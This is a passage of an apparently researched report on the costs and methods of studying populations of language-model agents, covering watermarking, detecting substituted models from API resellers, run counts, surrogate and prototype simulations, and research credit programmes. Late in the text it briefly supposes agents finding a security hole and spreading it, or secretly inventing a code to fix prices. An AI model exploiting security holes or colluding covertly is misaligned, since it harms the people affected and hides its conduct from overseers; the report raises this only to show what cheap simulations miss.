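Watermarking is a recent example. When several words would fit equally well, the software normally picks one with a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company now makes this choice using a secret key and the few preceding words, which leaves a pattern that anyone with the key can detect. Anthropic announced the change for future models on 14 August 2026 and said it would add watermarks to older ones. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists Opus 4.8 as watermarked. Qian reported results from Opus 4.8 in July, so a re-run today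 would use the same model name but a different source of randomness.

Anthropic found that watermarking had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. These tests don't show whether different agents' choices remain independent. A watermark could use arbitrary choices, such as a toss-up between Q and M. Agents in a naming game may write the same few words before the letter, so the watermark might lead them to pick the same letter more often than they would by chance. A researcher could check this by comparing new choices with ones saved from the same model before it had a watermark.

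Watermarks can also interfere with experiments on temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts temperatures other than the default through the older API version, but its text may not carry the watermark at those settings. A study that compares the default temperature with another could therefore also be comparing watermarked text with unwatermarked text.

Researchers can check whether a model's answers have shifted during a study by asking it a fixed question many times at the start and again at the end. With 1,000 calls each time, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of six percentage points in an evenly split choice. At Qian's average price of $0.003 per call, the two tests would cost about $6 in total.

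Some API resellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers, which can attract researchers who face regional restrictions or can't afford official prices, and found widespread substitution. One reseller's "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The paper recommends testing an API in at least three separate sessions and treating it as suspect if its accuracy or response time varies too much. Response times are weak evidence alone because they can also vary when a server is busy.

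*KBF* (2026) compares a suspect API's answers with those of the official one. In tests on 16 APIs, it caught all 155 substitutions that the researchers considered economically relevant and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. But the method needs answers from the official model, so researchers could check a reseller's copy of a retired model only if someone had saved official answers before it was retired.

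A reseller that replaces only some replies is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest APIs. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by which tools they choose. This may suit agent studies better because small changes to a prompt rarely change those choices. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) warns that a dishonest reseller could train a weaker model to imitate a better one's fingerprint, so none of these tests is conclusive.

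In a 24-agent game, a substitute model that wrote 10% of the replies would affect two or three agents per round. The affected agents would differ each time, so the substitute wouldn't act like a planted minority that always plays one letter. But it could change which convention wins when the group is evenly divided, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the outcome to the advertised model.

### How many runs are enough

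A run counts as only one observation if all its agents always end up using the same letter, and even partial agreement reduces how much each extra agent adds. When agents' outcomes have a correlation of ρ within a run, N agents provide as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 agents provide about as much information as ten independent agents, and adding more can't raise this number above ten. More runs are then the only way to get a much more precise estimate.

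To estimate an outcome's frequency p to within a margin d at the 95% confidence level, a study needs about

1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

runs. If the outcome occurs half the time and the margin is 10 percentage points, this comes to 96 runs. At $50 each, a single run that looks affordable becomes a $4,800 study. With 24 agents per run, a researcher who wrongly counted all 2,304 agents as independent would report a margin of 2 points instead of 10.

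The number of runs needed depends on the question. The table's comparisons between two versions of an experiment assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Question | Runs | Cost at $50 per run |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a 50% outcome occur, to within 10 points? | 96 | $4,800 |
| How often does it occur, to within 5 points? | 384 | $19,200 |
| Does a new rule raise the rate from 50% to 70%? | About 180 in total | $9,000 |
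| Does a new rule raise the rate from 50% to 60%? | About 770 in total | $38,500 |
| Does an outcome with a 5% rate appear at least once (95% chance)? | 59 | $2,950 |
| What is the average result, to within 3 points, if runs typically differ from it by 5 points? | About 14 | $700 |

Some studies need few runs because their results vary little. A short pilot can show this before a researcher pays for the main study, but a pilot of three or four runs could easily miss a second outcome.

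When a team does only a few runs to save money, others may also find it hard to tell whether they have reproduced its result. Suppose an outcome occurred in seven of eight original runs but only three of eight new ones. Despite its size, this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.12 on Fisher's exact test). A larger re-run would help, but the eight original runs would still be consistent with a wide range of rates.

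### Results on other models

*SimCity* (Feng, Lu et al., 2025) simulated an economy with up to 1,000 households, as well as firms, a government and a central bank. Each run lasted 180 simulated months, and GPT-4o mini made most of the decisions. The simulation reproduced several patterns known from real economies, including lower inflation when unemployment was higher and a smaller share of income spent on food as households grew richer. The patterns appeared in three sets of experiments with different random seeds, and Feng and colleagues reported that the basic relationships held when they switched to GPT-5.

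This is encouraging evidence that some population results carry over to a newer model, but three repetitions are too few to establish how reliably they occur. A pattern that appears in 37% of runs would appear in all three about 5% of the time. Matching the direction of a relationship is also easier than matching its size.

Some patterns may come from the rules of the simulation. Households in SimCity must spend a minimum amount on essentials, so the share they spend on food would tend to fall as income rises, whichever model makes the decisions. Running the same economy with agents that follow simple random rules would show how much the language model contributes.

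More repetitions could be expensive. Feng and colleagues put the cost at about $0.25 per simulated month and around $180 for a 180-month run, but 180 months at $0.25 each would cost only $45. At $45 per run, 96 runs would cost $4,320; at $180, they would cost $17,280.

Feng and colleagues also failed to reproduce a result from Lengnick's 2013 economic simulation, in which agents follow fixed rules. Lengnick had reported that job vacancies fell as unemployment rose, but Feng and colleagues couldn't get this result from a public version of the code. No language model was involved, so a model's retirement or a hidden update can't explain the failure.

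Qian's population experiment on Opus 4.8 repeated the design of an earlier one on a small model. Neither of these populations, nor another on a small model, showed the smooth response to incentives that the theory predicted. The negative result therefore held across models, but the behaviour behind it differed. One small-model population didn't respond to the incentives at all, while the Opus agents clustered.

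These studies and the widely varying tipping points in Ashery and colleagues' naming game suggest that broad patterns are more likely to carry over than exact thresholds, but there are too few studies to be confident.

Newer models can also make it impossible to copy an old design exactly. In the naming game, agents chose a letter before giving a reason. Researchers can't turn off reasoning on Opus 5.5, so an agent may work through the problem before it writes the letter.

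A researcher who replicates an experiment on a new model should also do some reruns on the old model while it is still available. If both sets of runs use the same harness in the same week, the researcher can be more confident that a difference comes from the model.

### What to save

A published study should include:

- the snapshot name, the model and host reported with each reply, and the date and time of each call
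- the API version, client-library version and all settings, including those left at their defaults
- every prompt as sent and every complete reply
- the code for the harness and the analysis, with the random seeds for pairings and turn order
- every failed, repeated or excluded call, and every decision the harness changed
- token counts and costs, including pilots and abandoned runs
- the model's answers to the fixed test questions at the start and end of the study

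The changes a harness makes are easy to overlook. Feng and colleagues used simple checks to block extreme decisions, such as changing a price by several orders of magnitude. A replication without the same checks could produce a different economy.

Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle. At about four characters per token, the billion input tokens in a 1,000-agent run take up around 4 gigabytes, and most of that is repeated history. Saving each message once, along with the code that rebuilds the prompts, would take much less space.

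Saving only the text that the harness sends may not capture the whole conversation. In November 2026, Anthropic began testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its servers, so that each request contains only the new messages. Anthropic deletes the stored conversation within an hour of its last use, so a researcher who uses this feature needs to save the whole conversation separately.

Reasoning can be missing from the record too. Claude Haiku 5.5's replies omit the text of its reasoning by default, but researchers can request summaries. They have to request them before the run, because asking the same question again may produce different reasoning.

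## Which findings need many agents, long runs or frontier models

High prices, usage limits and short model lifetimes matter most if they block important results. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. Some group behaviour appears only with many agents, in long runs or with frontier models.
2. Researchers outside the AI companies can't afford experiments on that scale.
3. No cheaper design answers the same question.

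Research credits, public grants and open-weight models help determine how much research outsiders can afford. The other two premises are about the experiments themselves, and researchers have begun to test both.

### How large a group can agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how large a group of agents can be and still reach a unanimous decision. Each agent held one of two opinions, which were meaningless letters, and the group began evenly split. The harness repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of every other agent's opinion and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory.

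With 50 agents and ten rounds, all 20 runs on Claude 3 Opus and all 20 on GPT-4 Turbo ended with every agent agreeing, while no runs on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but didn't reach it within the ten rounds.

For nearly every model, one formula described how agents chose. If m is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, an agent picks the first with probability

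P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1].

The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When the group is split 60 to 40, an agent joins the majority about 60% of the time if β is 1 and 80% of the time if β is 3.5.

The same formula describes a simple model of a magnet, so De Marzo and colleagues could use that model's theory. The group stays divided when β is below 1 and soon becomes unanimous when β is above about ½ × ln N, where N is the number of agents. Between these values, a majority forms but some agents keep dissenting, and the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with N.

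In most models β fell as groups grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which unanimity became practically impossible. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold for unanimity at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In an experiment with only 20 agents, all four models would probably have reached unanimity, and the difference between them would not have been visible.

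De Marzo and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus out of the tests of group size because it was too expensive, and timed only one GPT-4 Turbo run with 1,000 agents. Doubling the group doubles both the number of prompts and the length of the list in each one, so the input quadruples. If each agent takes up five tokens in the list, ten rounds with 1,000 agents use 50 million input tokens, which would now cost about $200 on Claude Opus 5.5 or $10 on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude 3 Opus has since been retired, so running the missing tests would also require Anthropic's approval.

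### A large-group result from one agent at a time

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement on six models and proposed that the limit comes from how agents read a long list. GPT-4o agents followed a 75-to-25 majority at every group size, but became worse at following a slight majority as the list grew. This decline disappeared when Itkin added the vote totals to the prompt.

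The explanation may not be quite right. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in simple counting tasks as lists got longer. In one of Itkin's own controls, which asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its performance didn't decline with group size either. GPT-4o may be able to count the list but not do so when asked for its opinion.

Either way, a researcher can measure the effect without a population. Because the agents have no memory, the researcher can invent a list of 999 opinions, show it to a single agent many times and calculate β from the answers. Five hundred such calls would cost about $10 on Opus 5.5, compared with $200 for the live run. This is a serious objection to the first premise, because one agent's answers are enough to predict how the group's behaviour changes with size.

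The prediction still depends on what counts as agreement. Itkin found that β stayed near 1.9 for a DeepSeek model however long the list was, and concluded that its groups have no size limit. By De Marzo and colleagues' standard, the limit would be about 45 agents, because ½ × ln N passes 1.9 there. Both can be correct because, in theory, a very large group with this β settles with about 97% of agents on one side, which is a lasting majority but not unanimity. The different standards may also help explain why Itkin put GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents instead of 80.

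### Which convention a group adopts

Ashery and colleagues found that naming-game groups of up to 200 agents converged about as quickly as groups of 24. But group size can affect which option wins. In a follow-up from the same research group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) reduced the game to two words at a time. They used four models and eleven word pairs with social meanings, such as "her" and "his".

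Larger groups settled on the same word more consistently across runs. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and in 72%, 98% and 100% as the size increased. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the agents' shared tendencies determine the result.

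The group size at which the outcome became certain was 2 agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for the open-weight model QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". For one pair, group size reversed the preference. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

These results support the first premise, although a group of six costs little to run. A group of 10,000 could be expensive. Each of Flint and colleagues' rounds had as many pairings as agents, so 50 rounds with 10,000 agents would involve 500,000 pairings and take a million calls. At Qian's average price of $0.003 per call, one run would cost about $3,000, and the 1,000 runs that Flint and colleagues used for some estimates would cost $3 million.

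They avoided this cost by storing the model's choices in advance. An agent remembered at most five games, and each game had four possible combinations of its own word and its partner's. That makes

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

possible memories. Flint and colleagues gave the model each memory, recorded the probability it assigned to each word, and let simulated agents draw their choices from the resulting table. The simulations closely matched games with live calls, and a population of 10,000 needed no more calls than one of 24.

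So the third premise is false for this game. But the method quickly becomes impractical as the game gets more complex, because the number of possible memories grows so fast. There are 1.4 million with a ten-game memory, and about 10 billion with a five-game memory and ten words instead of two, as in the original naming game.

Models that reason before answering are also more expensive to tabulate. The probability of the final word depends on reasoning that differs each time, so a researcher would have to ask the same question many times to estimate it. A hundred answers for each of the 1,365 memories would cost about $3,100 on Opus 5.5 if each answer used 1,000 reasoning tokens.

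### How long a run has to be

Stopping runs early can change a result, not just leave it incomplete. In Flint and colleagues' larger groups, runs that ended on the less favoured word took longer on average than the others. A researcher who stopped every run at the same early round and counted only those that had already settled on a word would overstate the favoured word's advantage.

Longer runs don't always help. Beyond the critical size in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the expected time to unanimity grows exponentially with the number of agents, so paying for twice as many rounds would make little difference. Fitting β from short runs and using it to calculate the expected time is more informative.

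Both experiments used agents with short memories or none, but the usual argument for long runs is that the effects of past interactions accumulate. Itkin tested this by giving a DeepSeek model controlled records of past interactions and asking it to update an attitude. Earlier interactions had 47% as much influence as the current one, and nearly all of that came from the most recent few. If past interactions generally lose influence this fast, a simulation with a short memory could replace a long run.

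One model's attitudes are limited evidence for that conclusion. An agent might ignore most old conversations and still remember that another agent cheated it 80 rounds ago. None of these experiments followed agents with detailed memories for hundreds of rounds, so the claim that some behaviour needs long runs remains largely untested. Keeping full histories also makes costs grow fastest in such runs.

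### How capable the model has to be

De Marzo and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, could reach agreement in larger groups. But the study compared few models, and the estimated maximum group size differed twelvefold between snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o dated a month apart in 2024. A general measure of ability is therefore a poor guide to how large a group of agents using a particular model can be and still reach agreement.

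Results can also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Itkin rebuilt EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household decides every month whether to work and how much to spend, and based the households' behaviour on decisions from DeepSeek. Economists often find that inflation is higher when unemployment is lower, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. In the simulation, the correlation between the two was −0.43 when the model answered immediately and −0.73 when it reasoned first. A researcher who turned off reasoning to save money would have found a much weaker relationship.

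Cheap models can also fail to produce anything worth studying, as in Qian's earlier attempt, where a small model did not respond to the incentives. But cheaper models usually gain a frontier model's abilities later, so a researcher studying whether agents of a certain ability can coordinate may be able to wait for the price to fall. Waiting doesn't work for a study of how one company's current model behaves in a group, because the company may retire the model first.

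### When a bigger experiment adds little

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested which features of a simulation make its agents express a wider range of opinions. Yao, an independent researcher who paid for the work personally, put 100 questions from real users to seven models. Some agents had no assigned identity, while others had descriptions ranging from a one-sentence occupation to a biography of about 150 words. Agents answered once, answered three times with follow-up prompts, or discussed the question in groups of five for three rounds. The study produced on the order of 300,000 responses.

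To compare them, Yao used a model to extract the opinions from each response and measured how much they differed in meaning. Naming an occupation produced most of the achievable increase in diversity. Adding age, race, gender and location didn't consistently increase diversity and reduced it on some models. Raising the temperature had almost no effect. Replacing the biography with one sentence would save about 190 tokens per call, roughly half the length of Qian's average prompt.

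The study is weaker evidence about population size, because every discussion had five agents. It did vary the number of identities, and going from 5 to 20 barely changed the average distance between opinions. But when Yao split the 20 into four groups, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Part of this is noise, since random halves of the answers from agents with no identity differed by about 30% on the same measure. Still, a few agents may be enough to estimate the average distance between opinions, while finding the full range takes more.

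Discussion also weakened the effect of giving agents identities. Full biographies increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 82% when agents answered follow-up prompts alone, but by only 15% when they talked to one another. A researcher who only wants varied opinions could skip the discussion, but a survey of separate agents wouldn't reveal this loss of variety, because it arises only when agents interact.

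### Replacing agents with a fitted rule

Flint and colleagues' table needs an entry for every possible memory. Itkin's method avoids this by fitting a surrogate, a simple rule that stands in for the language model and also covers situations the researcher never asked it about. The method has five main steps:

1. Work out what each agent sees and remembers.
2. Check that the result of interest depends on the agents' behaviour at all.
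3. Collect a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from the model, using the original simulation's prompts.
4. Fit a rule with between 2 and 12 adjustable numbers to those decisions.
5. Simulate a population that follows the rule on a laptop, and compare it with the published result.

The second step can save a researcher from paying to confirm a result that comes from the simulation's design. EconAgent had reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin replaced the language model with households that flipped a coin to decide whether to work, and got −0.998. Output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many agents work, so the correlation is not evidence about the language model.

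The Phillips curve did depend on behaviour. In the original simulation, the correlation was −0.619. With one reasoning prompt, a rule fitted to DeepSeek's decisions gave −0.665, but rules fitted to related models gave −0.78 and −0.84. Collecting 3,000 decisions cost $0.44, and collecting 6,000 cost $0.67. Researchers can easily afford to test several models at that price, but they will probably reproduce the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

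### Why the fitted rule sometimes stops improving

Itkin's theory is about the simplest surrogate, which treats the whole population as one average agent. Suppose every agent sees the same inflation figure g and responds with f(g) plus random variation of its own, with standard deviation σ. The average response of N agents is then f(g) plus an error of about σ/√N. Four times as many agents halve the error, so the average agent approximates a larger population more accurately.

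The average-agent model can be wrong when agents see slightly different figures. Suppose an agent works with probability 90% when it sees the true figure, 95% when the figure is slightly too high and 70% when it is slightly too low. If half the agents see the high figure and half see the low one, 82.5% work on average, but the model predicts 90%. Adding agents doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the agents' nonlinear response to the figure, not from chance.

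The error therefore falls as 1/√N only until it reaches this fixed bias. If the bias is b and agents' responses to their different signals have variance v, improvement stops near

N = v / b².

For DeepSeek's decisions about work, which had a strongly curved response, adding agents would stop improving the result at about 29 agents. The error was 0.018 with 100 agents and stayed there up to 3,200. For decisions about spending, where the response was almost straight, improvement would continue until about 25,000 agents.

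Errors that agents share are harder to average away. If everyone in a community sees the same distorted news, the surrogate's error falls as the number of communities grows, regardless of how many agents each one has. If agents see only their neighbours, the error depends on the network and can grow with the population. Modelling each community separately fixes the shared-news problem. The network problem requires a model that tracks pairs of connected agents, and often their memories too.

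Itkin tested the theory on 13 sets of decisions from models built by five companies, and its main predictions held for 12 of them. But these tests compared the average agent with a population following the fitted rule, not with a live population of language-model agents. The figures of 29 and 25,000 therefore show when averaging stops working, not how closely the fitted rule matches the model.

Fitted traders are particularly weak at reproducing rare events. TwinMarket, a simulated stock market with language-model investors, produced the occasional extreme price changes seen in real markets. Itkin's fitted traders reproduced the investors' habits, such as copying their peers, but the extreme changes disappeared when trades had a moderate effect on prices. They returned when Itkin increased that effect, but its correct size couldn't be determined from the language models' decisions.

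### One call for each type of agent

Studies can also save calls by letting similar agents share them. AgentTorch, a simulator by Chopra and colleagues, modelled COVID-19 in New York City with a million agents. According to Itkin, it divides the population into demographic types, asks the language model what one member of each type would do, and applies the answer to everyone of that type. Ordinary code then simulates the spread of infection.

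With one call per type per round, a simulation with 50 types and 100 rounds takes 5,000 calls instead of 100 million. At $0.003 per call, that costs $15 instead of $300,000.

The method works best when people of the same type respond similarly to the same public information. When Itkin tested it with real DeepSeek decisions about staying at home, the error shrank as the number of types grew. Infection depends on who meets whom, and a simplified model in which anyone could infect anyone else overestimated the peak. The simulator therefore has to track individual contacts even when agents of the same type share decisions.

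Sharing a single answer among agents of the same type is much less suitable for simulating bargaining or deception. Two such agents may have had different partners, and one of them may have been cheated. The simulation loses that difference if both give the same answer.

### Simulating prototypes

*APS*, short for Adaptive Prototype Simulation, keeps more differences between agents and checks its own estimates. In each round, it follows four steps:

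1. Group the agents by similar profiles and query the model for a few prototypes in each group.
2. Estimate every other agent's answer from up to five of the most similar prototypes.
3. Query the agents with the most unusual profiles directly.
4. Query a random sample of the agents whose answers were only estimated, and use the errors to correct the population totals.

For example, if the estimates put support for a policy at 40% and the sample suggests they are 5 points too low, the corrected total is 45%. With 10,000 agents and the same number of calls, this correction cut the error in the final totals by about three-quarters.

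The main test simulated public opinion after a chemical attack on a subway. Agents had profiles based on an international survey. In each of eight rounds, they saw the previous answers of ten neighbours and chose among five opinions. The researchers also ran full simulations, with a model call for every agent in every round, and compared the final results.

| Agents | Full run | Prototype run | Difference in totals (JSD) | Agents with the same answer |
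|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80,000 calls, 1.5 hours, $6.12 | 20,800 calls, 23 minutes, $1.57 | 0.014 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 800,000 calls, 14.7 hours, $60.14 | 172,000 calls, 3.2 hours, $12.94 | 0.021 | 64% |
| 1 million | 8 million calls, 19.6 hours | 83,400 calls, 2.8 hours | 0.062 | 52% |
| 10 million | 80 million calls, 9.56 days | 209,900 calls, 26.6 hours | 0.094 | 54% |

The simulations of the two largest populations ran on a different small model through a free service, so they have no dollar cost. At the average price per call of the 100,000-agent run, the full simulation of 10 million agents would have cost about $6,000 and the prototype version $16. The full simulation made 381 times as many calls as the prototype version but took only about nine times as long, because the prototype version spent most of its time on grouping agents and other local computing.

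Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two distributions are identical, and even the small values in the table can reflect large differences. In a vote between two options, 0.021 is the gap between a 50–50 result and a 70–30 one, and 0.094 is the gap between 50–50 and about 89–11. These figures assume natural logarithms; with base-2 logarithms, the gaps would be three to five points smaller. At 10 million agents, nearly half the agents also had a different answer with prototypes than in the full run. Prototypes gave a useful picture of 10,000 agents, but at the largest scale a researcher could easily draw the wrong conclusion about public opinion.

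Measuring only the final round can also miss earlier errors. In a separate check with 10,000 agents, the JSD rose to 0.094 during the run before ending at 0.015. A study of how opinion changed would have been less accurate than a study of the final opinions.

A simpler method, which samples members of each group and estimates the spread of answers from them, came close to prototypes at the same cost. With 15,500 calls and 10,000 agents, it gave a JSD of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for prototypes. A lab that doesn't want to build the whole system might reasonably start with sampling.

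### What the cheaper designs miss

| Substitute | Rare events | Long memory | Private messages | New strategies | Behaviour peculiar to one frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored choices | Kept, if the probabilities are accurate | Too many memories to store | Lost | Only combinations of the listed actions | Kept, at a higher cost for reasoning models |
| Fitted rule | Often smoothed away | Kept only as a few numbers | Lost | Lost | Average tendencies kept |
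| Shared types | One answer may hide them or exaggerate them | Individual histories lost | Lost | A whole type must adopt them together | Kept in the answers collected |
| Prototypes | Easily missed | Tested only with each agent's last answer and its neighbours' | Not tested | Limited to the listed options in the tests | Kept for the agents queried |

The prototype run with 10 million agents queried about 0.26% of them in each round. If 100 agents with ordinary profiles would do something unusual in a particular round, and they were no more likely than others to be queried, the simulation would have a 77% chance of missing all of them. *APS* also proves that no method can avoid this problem without assumptions about how agents resemble one another, because two populations could give the same answer for every agent queried and opposite answers for the rest.

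Removing 100 agents from a population of 10 million may barely change the average opinion, but it can prevent an outcome that depends on one agent finding a security hole and telling the others. Similarly, if two agents invent a secret code to fix prices, a rule that maps the latest price to one of three actions can't represent that code, however many decisions the researcher used to fit the rule.

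The third premise is therefore weak for simple choices, shared public information and average outcomes, but much stronger for open-ended conversation, where researchers don't know in advance which actions to list.

Even there, researchers can often save money by using live agents for some stages and substitutes for others. They could first let small populations of live agents converse freely to see what they do, then build a surrogate for the behaviour that matters and use it to predict what happens in larger groups. Testing the prediction with a live run would cost about $250 for the 1,000-agent example, if the calls were as short as Qian's.

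One large run can be informative about whether a surrogate model of the agents is accurate. If the surrogate predicts that 98% of large populations will settle on one of two conventions and the live population settles on the other, the surrogate is probably wrong. A single run that agrees with the surrogate is weaker evidence, because a different model of the agents might have predicted the same outcome. If important behaviour appears only in large populations, the small populations run first may never show what the surrogate should include.

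### Watching agents that already interact

Researchers can also study agents that other people are paying to run. Public projects and websites can have more agents, longer histories and more capable models than a university could afford. The AI Village is a long-running example, though a small one.

Observing agents is a good way to find unexpected behaviour, but it is hard to explain that behaviour from observation alone. An observer may not know which models the agents use, what instructions they have or when a person has stepped in, and owners can change the models or instructions without notice. Researchers also can't rerun events to see whether a collapse in cooperation was typical or a fluke.

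Suppose hundreds of agents on a public forum start using the same phrase. They may have copied it from one another, or produced it independently because they run on the same model. A researcher could ask that model the same questions without showing it the forum. If the phrase appears just as often, copying isn't needed to explain it. Otherwise, the researcher could run two small live populations and let agents see each other's posts in only one of them.

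Outside events can sometimes partly substitute for control. If a provider points an alias to a new model on a known date, researchers can compare agents using the alias with agents using a fixed snapshot, before and after the change. Owners would have to disclose whether their agents use the alias or the snapshot, and the two groups might still influence each other.

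## Research credits from AI developers

Some questions about agent populations still need live runs, and several AI companies give academics research credits for free API use that can pay for these runs. The credits lower a lab's costs but usually leave its rate limits unchanged, and they don't guarantee that a model will stay available.

### Two grants of $1,000

OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits through its Researcher Access Program, which reopened in February 2025. The credits work on any publicly available OpenAI model and expire after 12 months. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. Successful applicants should receive their credits four to six weeks after a review ends, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Applicants must be affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, and must live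 in a country where OpenAI offers its API.

OpenAI's list of interests includes alignment, robustness, misuse and the effects of AI on society. Populations of agents aren't on the list, but OpenAI welcomes other topics. The list also includes work that draws on sociolinguistics, and a study of how conventions form would fit well there.

Anthropic has a similar programme for AI safety and alignment research on topics it considers high priority. As of March 2026, it reviewed applications on the first Monday of each month and normally gave $1,000, with more in rare cases. It received thousands of applications a month and replied only to successful applicants. The credits cover standard models but not nonpublic ones. Anthropic advises research programmes with many members to apply through one account, so a large group might have to share a single grant.

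Neither company relaxes its usage policy for grant holders. Anthropic takes action when an organization's rate of violations reaches a threshold. A population study of fraud or manipulation could reach it because the harness keeps resending what agents wrote. If 1,000 agents read the same forum, one message that breaks the rules could appear in 1,000 prompts in the next round.

### What $1,000 buys

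The number of calls a grant buys depends mostly on prompt length. In the earlier example with 1,000 agents and 10,000-token prompts, each call to Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.05, so $1,000 buys 20,000 calls. That is enough for one run of 1,000 agents interacting for 20 rounds, or four runs of 50 agents interacting for 100 rounds.

At $250 per run, $50 in credits would pay for a fifth of a run, and $1,000 would pay for four. Four runs make a complete but weak experiment, because if two outcomes were equally likely, all four runs would still end the same way one time in eight. Estimating an outcome's frequency to within 10 percentage points would take 96 runs and cost $24,000.

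At about $0.003 per call for short prompts, the same grant would pay for Qian's whole study seven times. The table uses the per-run costs from earlier examples.

| Experiment | Model | Cost per run | Complete runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game with 24 agents and 15 rounds | Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.08 | About 930 |
| 1,000 agents, 100 rounds, short prompts | Claude Opus 5.5 | $250 | 4 |
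| 1,000 agents, 100 rounds, long prompts | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,000 | None |
| The same with nine-tenths of the input cached | Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,680 | None |
| 1,000 agents, 100 rounds, long prompts | GPT-5.6 Luna | $260 | 3 |
| The same with nine-tenths of the input cached | GPT-5.6 Luna | $103 | 9 |

A $1,000 grant could therefore pay for a substantial study of the naming game, with nine versions run 96 times each and about $70 left for pilots. But it can't pay for even one long-prompt run on Opus, and it pays for too few such runs on Luna to estimate reliably how often an outcome occurs.

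### Delays and unused credits

A researcher who just misses one of OpenAI's quarterly reviews may wait about four and a half months for credits, which is longer than the three months' notice OpenAI gave before retiring some GPT-4o snapshots. An application tied to one snapshot could be out of date by the time the credits arrive, so it makes sense to name a second model and budget for the more expensive of the two.

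OpenAI doesn't extend or renew grants, but researchers can submit a new application that describes their progress. OpenAI also doesn't transfer credits between institutions, so a postdoc who changes universities mid-project has to apply again from the new one and may wait for another quarterly review.

Grant holders may still run into usage limits. OpenAI handles requests for higher rate limits separately, and a grant may not count toward the credit purchases that raise an account's tier, so a lab with $1,000 in free credits could still have a new account's limits. Anthropic's Start tier has a $500 monthly spending cap. If the cap applies to free credits, a lab could have to spread a $1,000 grant over two calendar months, though it would lose very little time if it started on the last day of a month.

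### Larger awards

Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives up to $20,000 in API credits, which recipients must spend within six months. Anthropic lists computer science among the eligible fields but is most interested in biology. Its reviewers consider how useful the model is for the proposed application. This criterion suits a lab using Claude to analyse genetic data better than one studying how Claude agents behave in a group.

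In a population study, $20,000 in credits would pay for four long-prompt runs on Opus 5.5. A lab might struggle to use the credits within six months, because a Start account capped at $500 a month could spend only $3,000 to $3,500 in that time. A lab should therefore ask Anthropic about its spending cap before applying.

In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits per project for research on rare genetic diseases. The maximum would have covered ten of the same runs, but the credits were not for research on AI agent populations.

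Google's Gemini Academic Program offers both credits and higher rate limits. *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* invites proposals on topics including evaluations and new agent abilities, and promises monthly reviews. It doesn't specify how much credit researchers receive, and Google may withdraw credits and API access at its discretion. These terms were the same in October 2025 and June 2026. Google also gives academics credits for its cloud services and generally decides on applications within six to eight weeks, according to its *Application guidelines*.

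Amazon's awards are larger and include cash. In the autumn 2025 round, the Agentic AI track offered up to $70,000 in unrestricted funds and $50,000 in AWS credits, according to the University of Manitoba's *Agentic AI*. The cash can buy calls from any provider, and $70,000 would pay for 14 long-prompt runs on Opus 5.5, though a lab would probably need some of it for salaries. Before counting on the AWS credits, the lab should check whether they cover other companies' models on Bedrock.

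Amazon Research Awards are harder to get. Proposals for one round were due on 12 November, with decisions promised for February, according to the University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals*. The University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026) reports that Amazon chose 68 recipients across six research areas.

Microsoft's earlier programme offered researchers up to $20,000 in credits in 2023 for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where they could use both GPT-4 and Llama 2, according to the University of British Columbia's *Microsoft accepting proposals for Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023). Access to both models would have made it particularly suitable for studying mixed populations. Proposals were due on 12 September and the credits expired on 31 January, which left less than five months for both review and experiments. The programme has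 since ended. Its successor focuses on agentic AI and will work with academics through a series of "Grand Challenges", according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

### Free ChatGPT is not free API use

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much bigger offer, free access to ChatGPT for 100,000 academics through 2027. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex, but not the API.

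Each participant was to get a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*. That would be worth about $2,400 at list price, more than twice the maximum API grant. Each researcher could also invite four collaborators.

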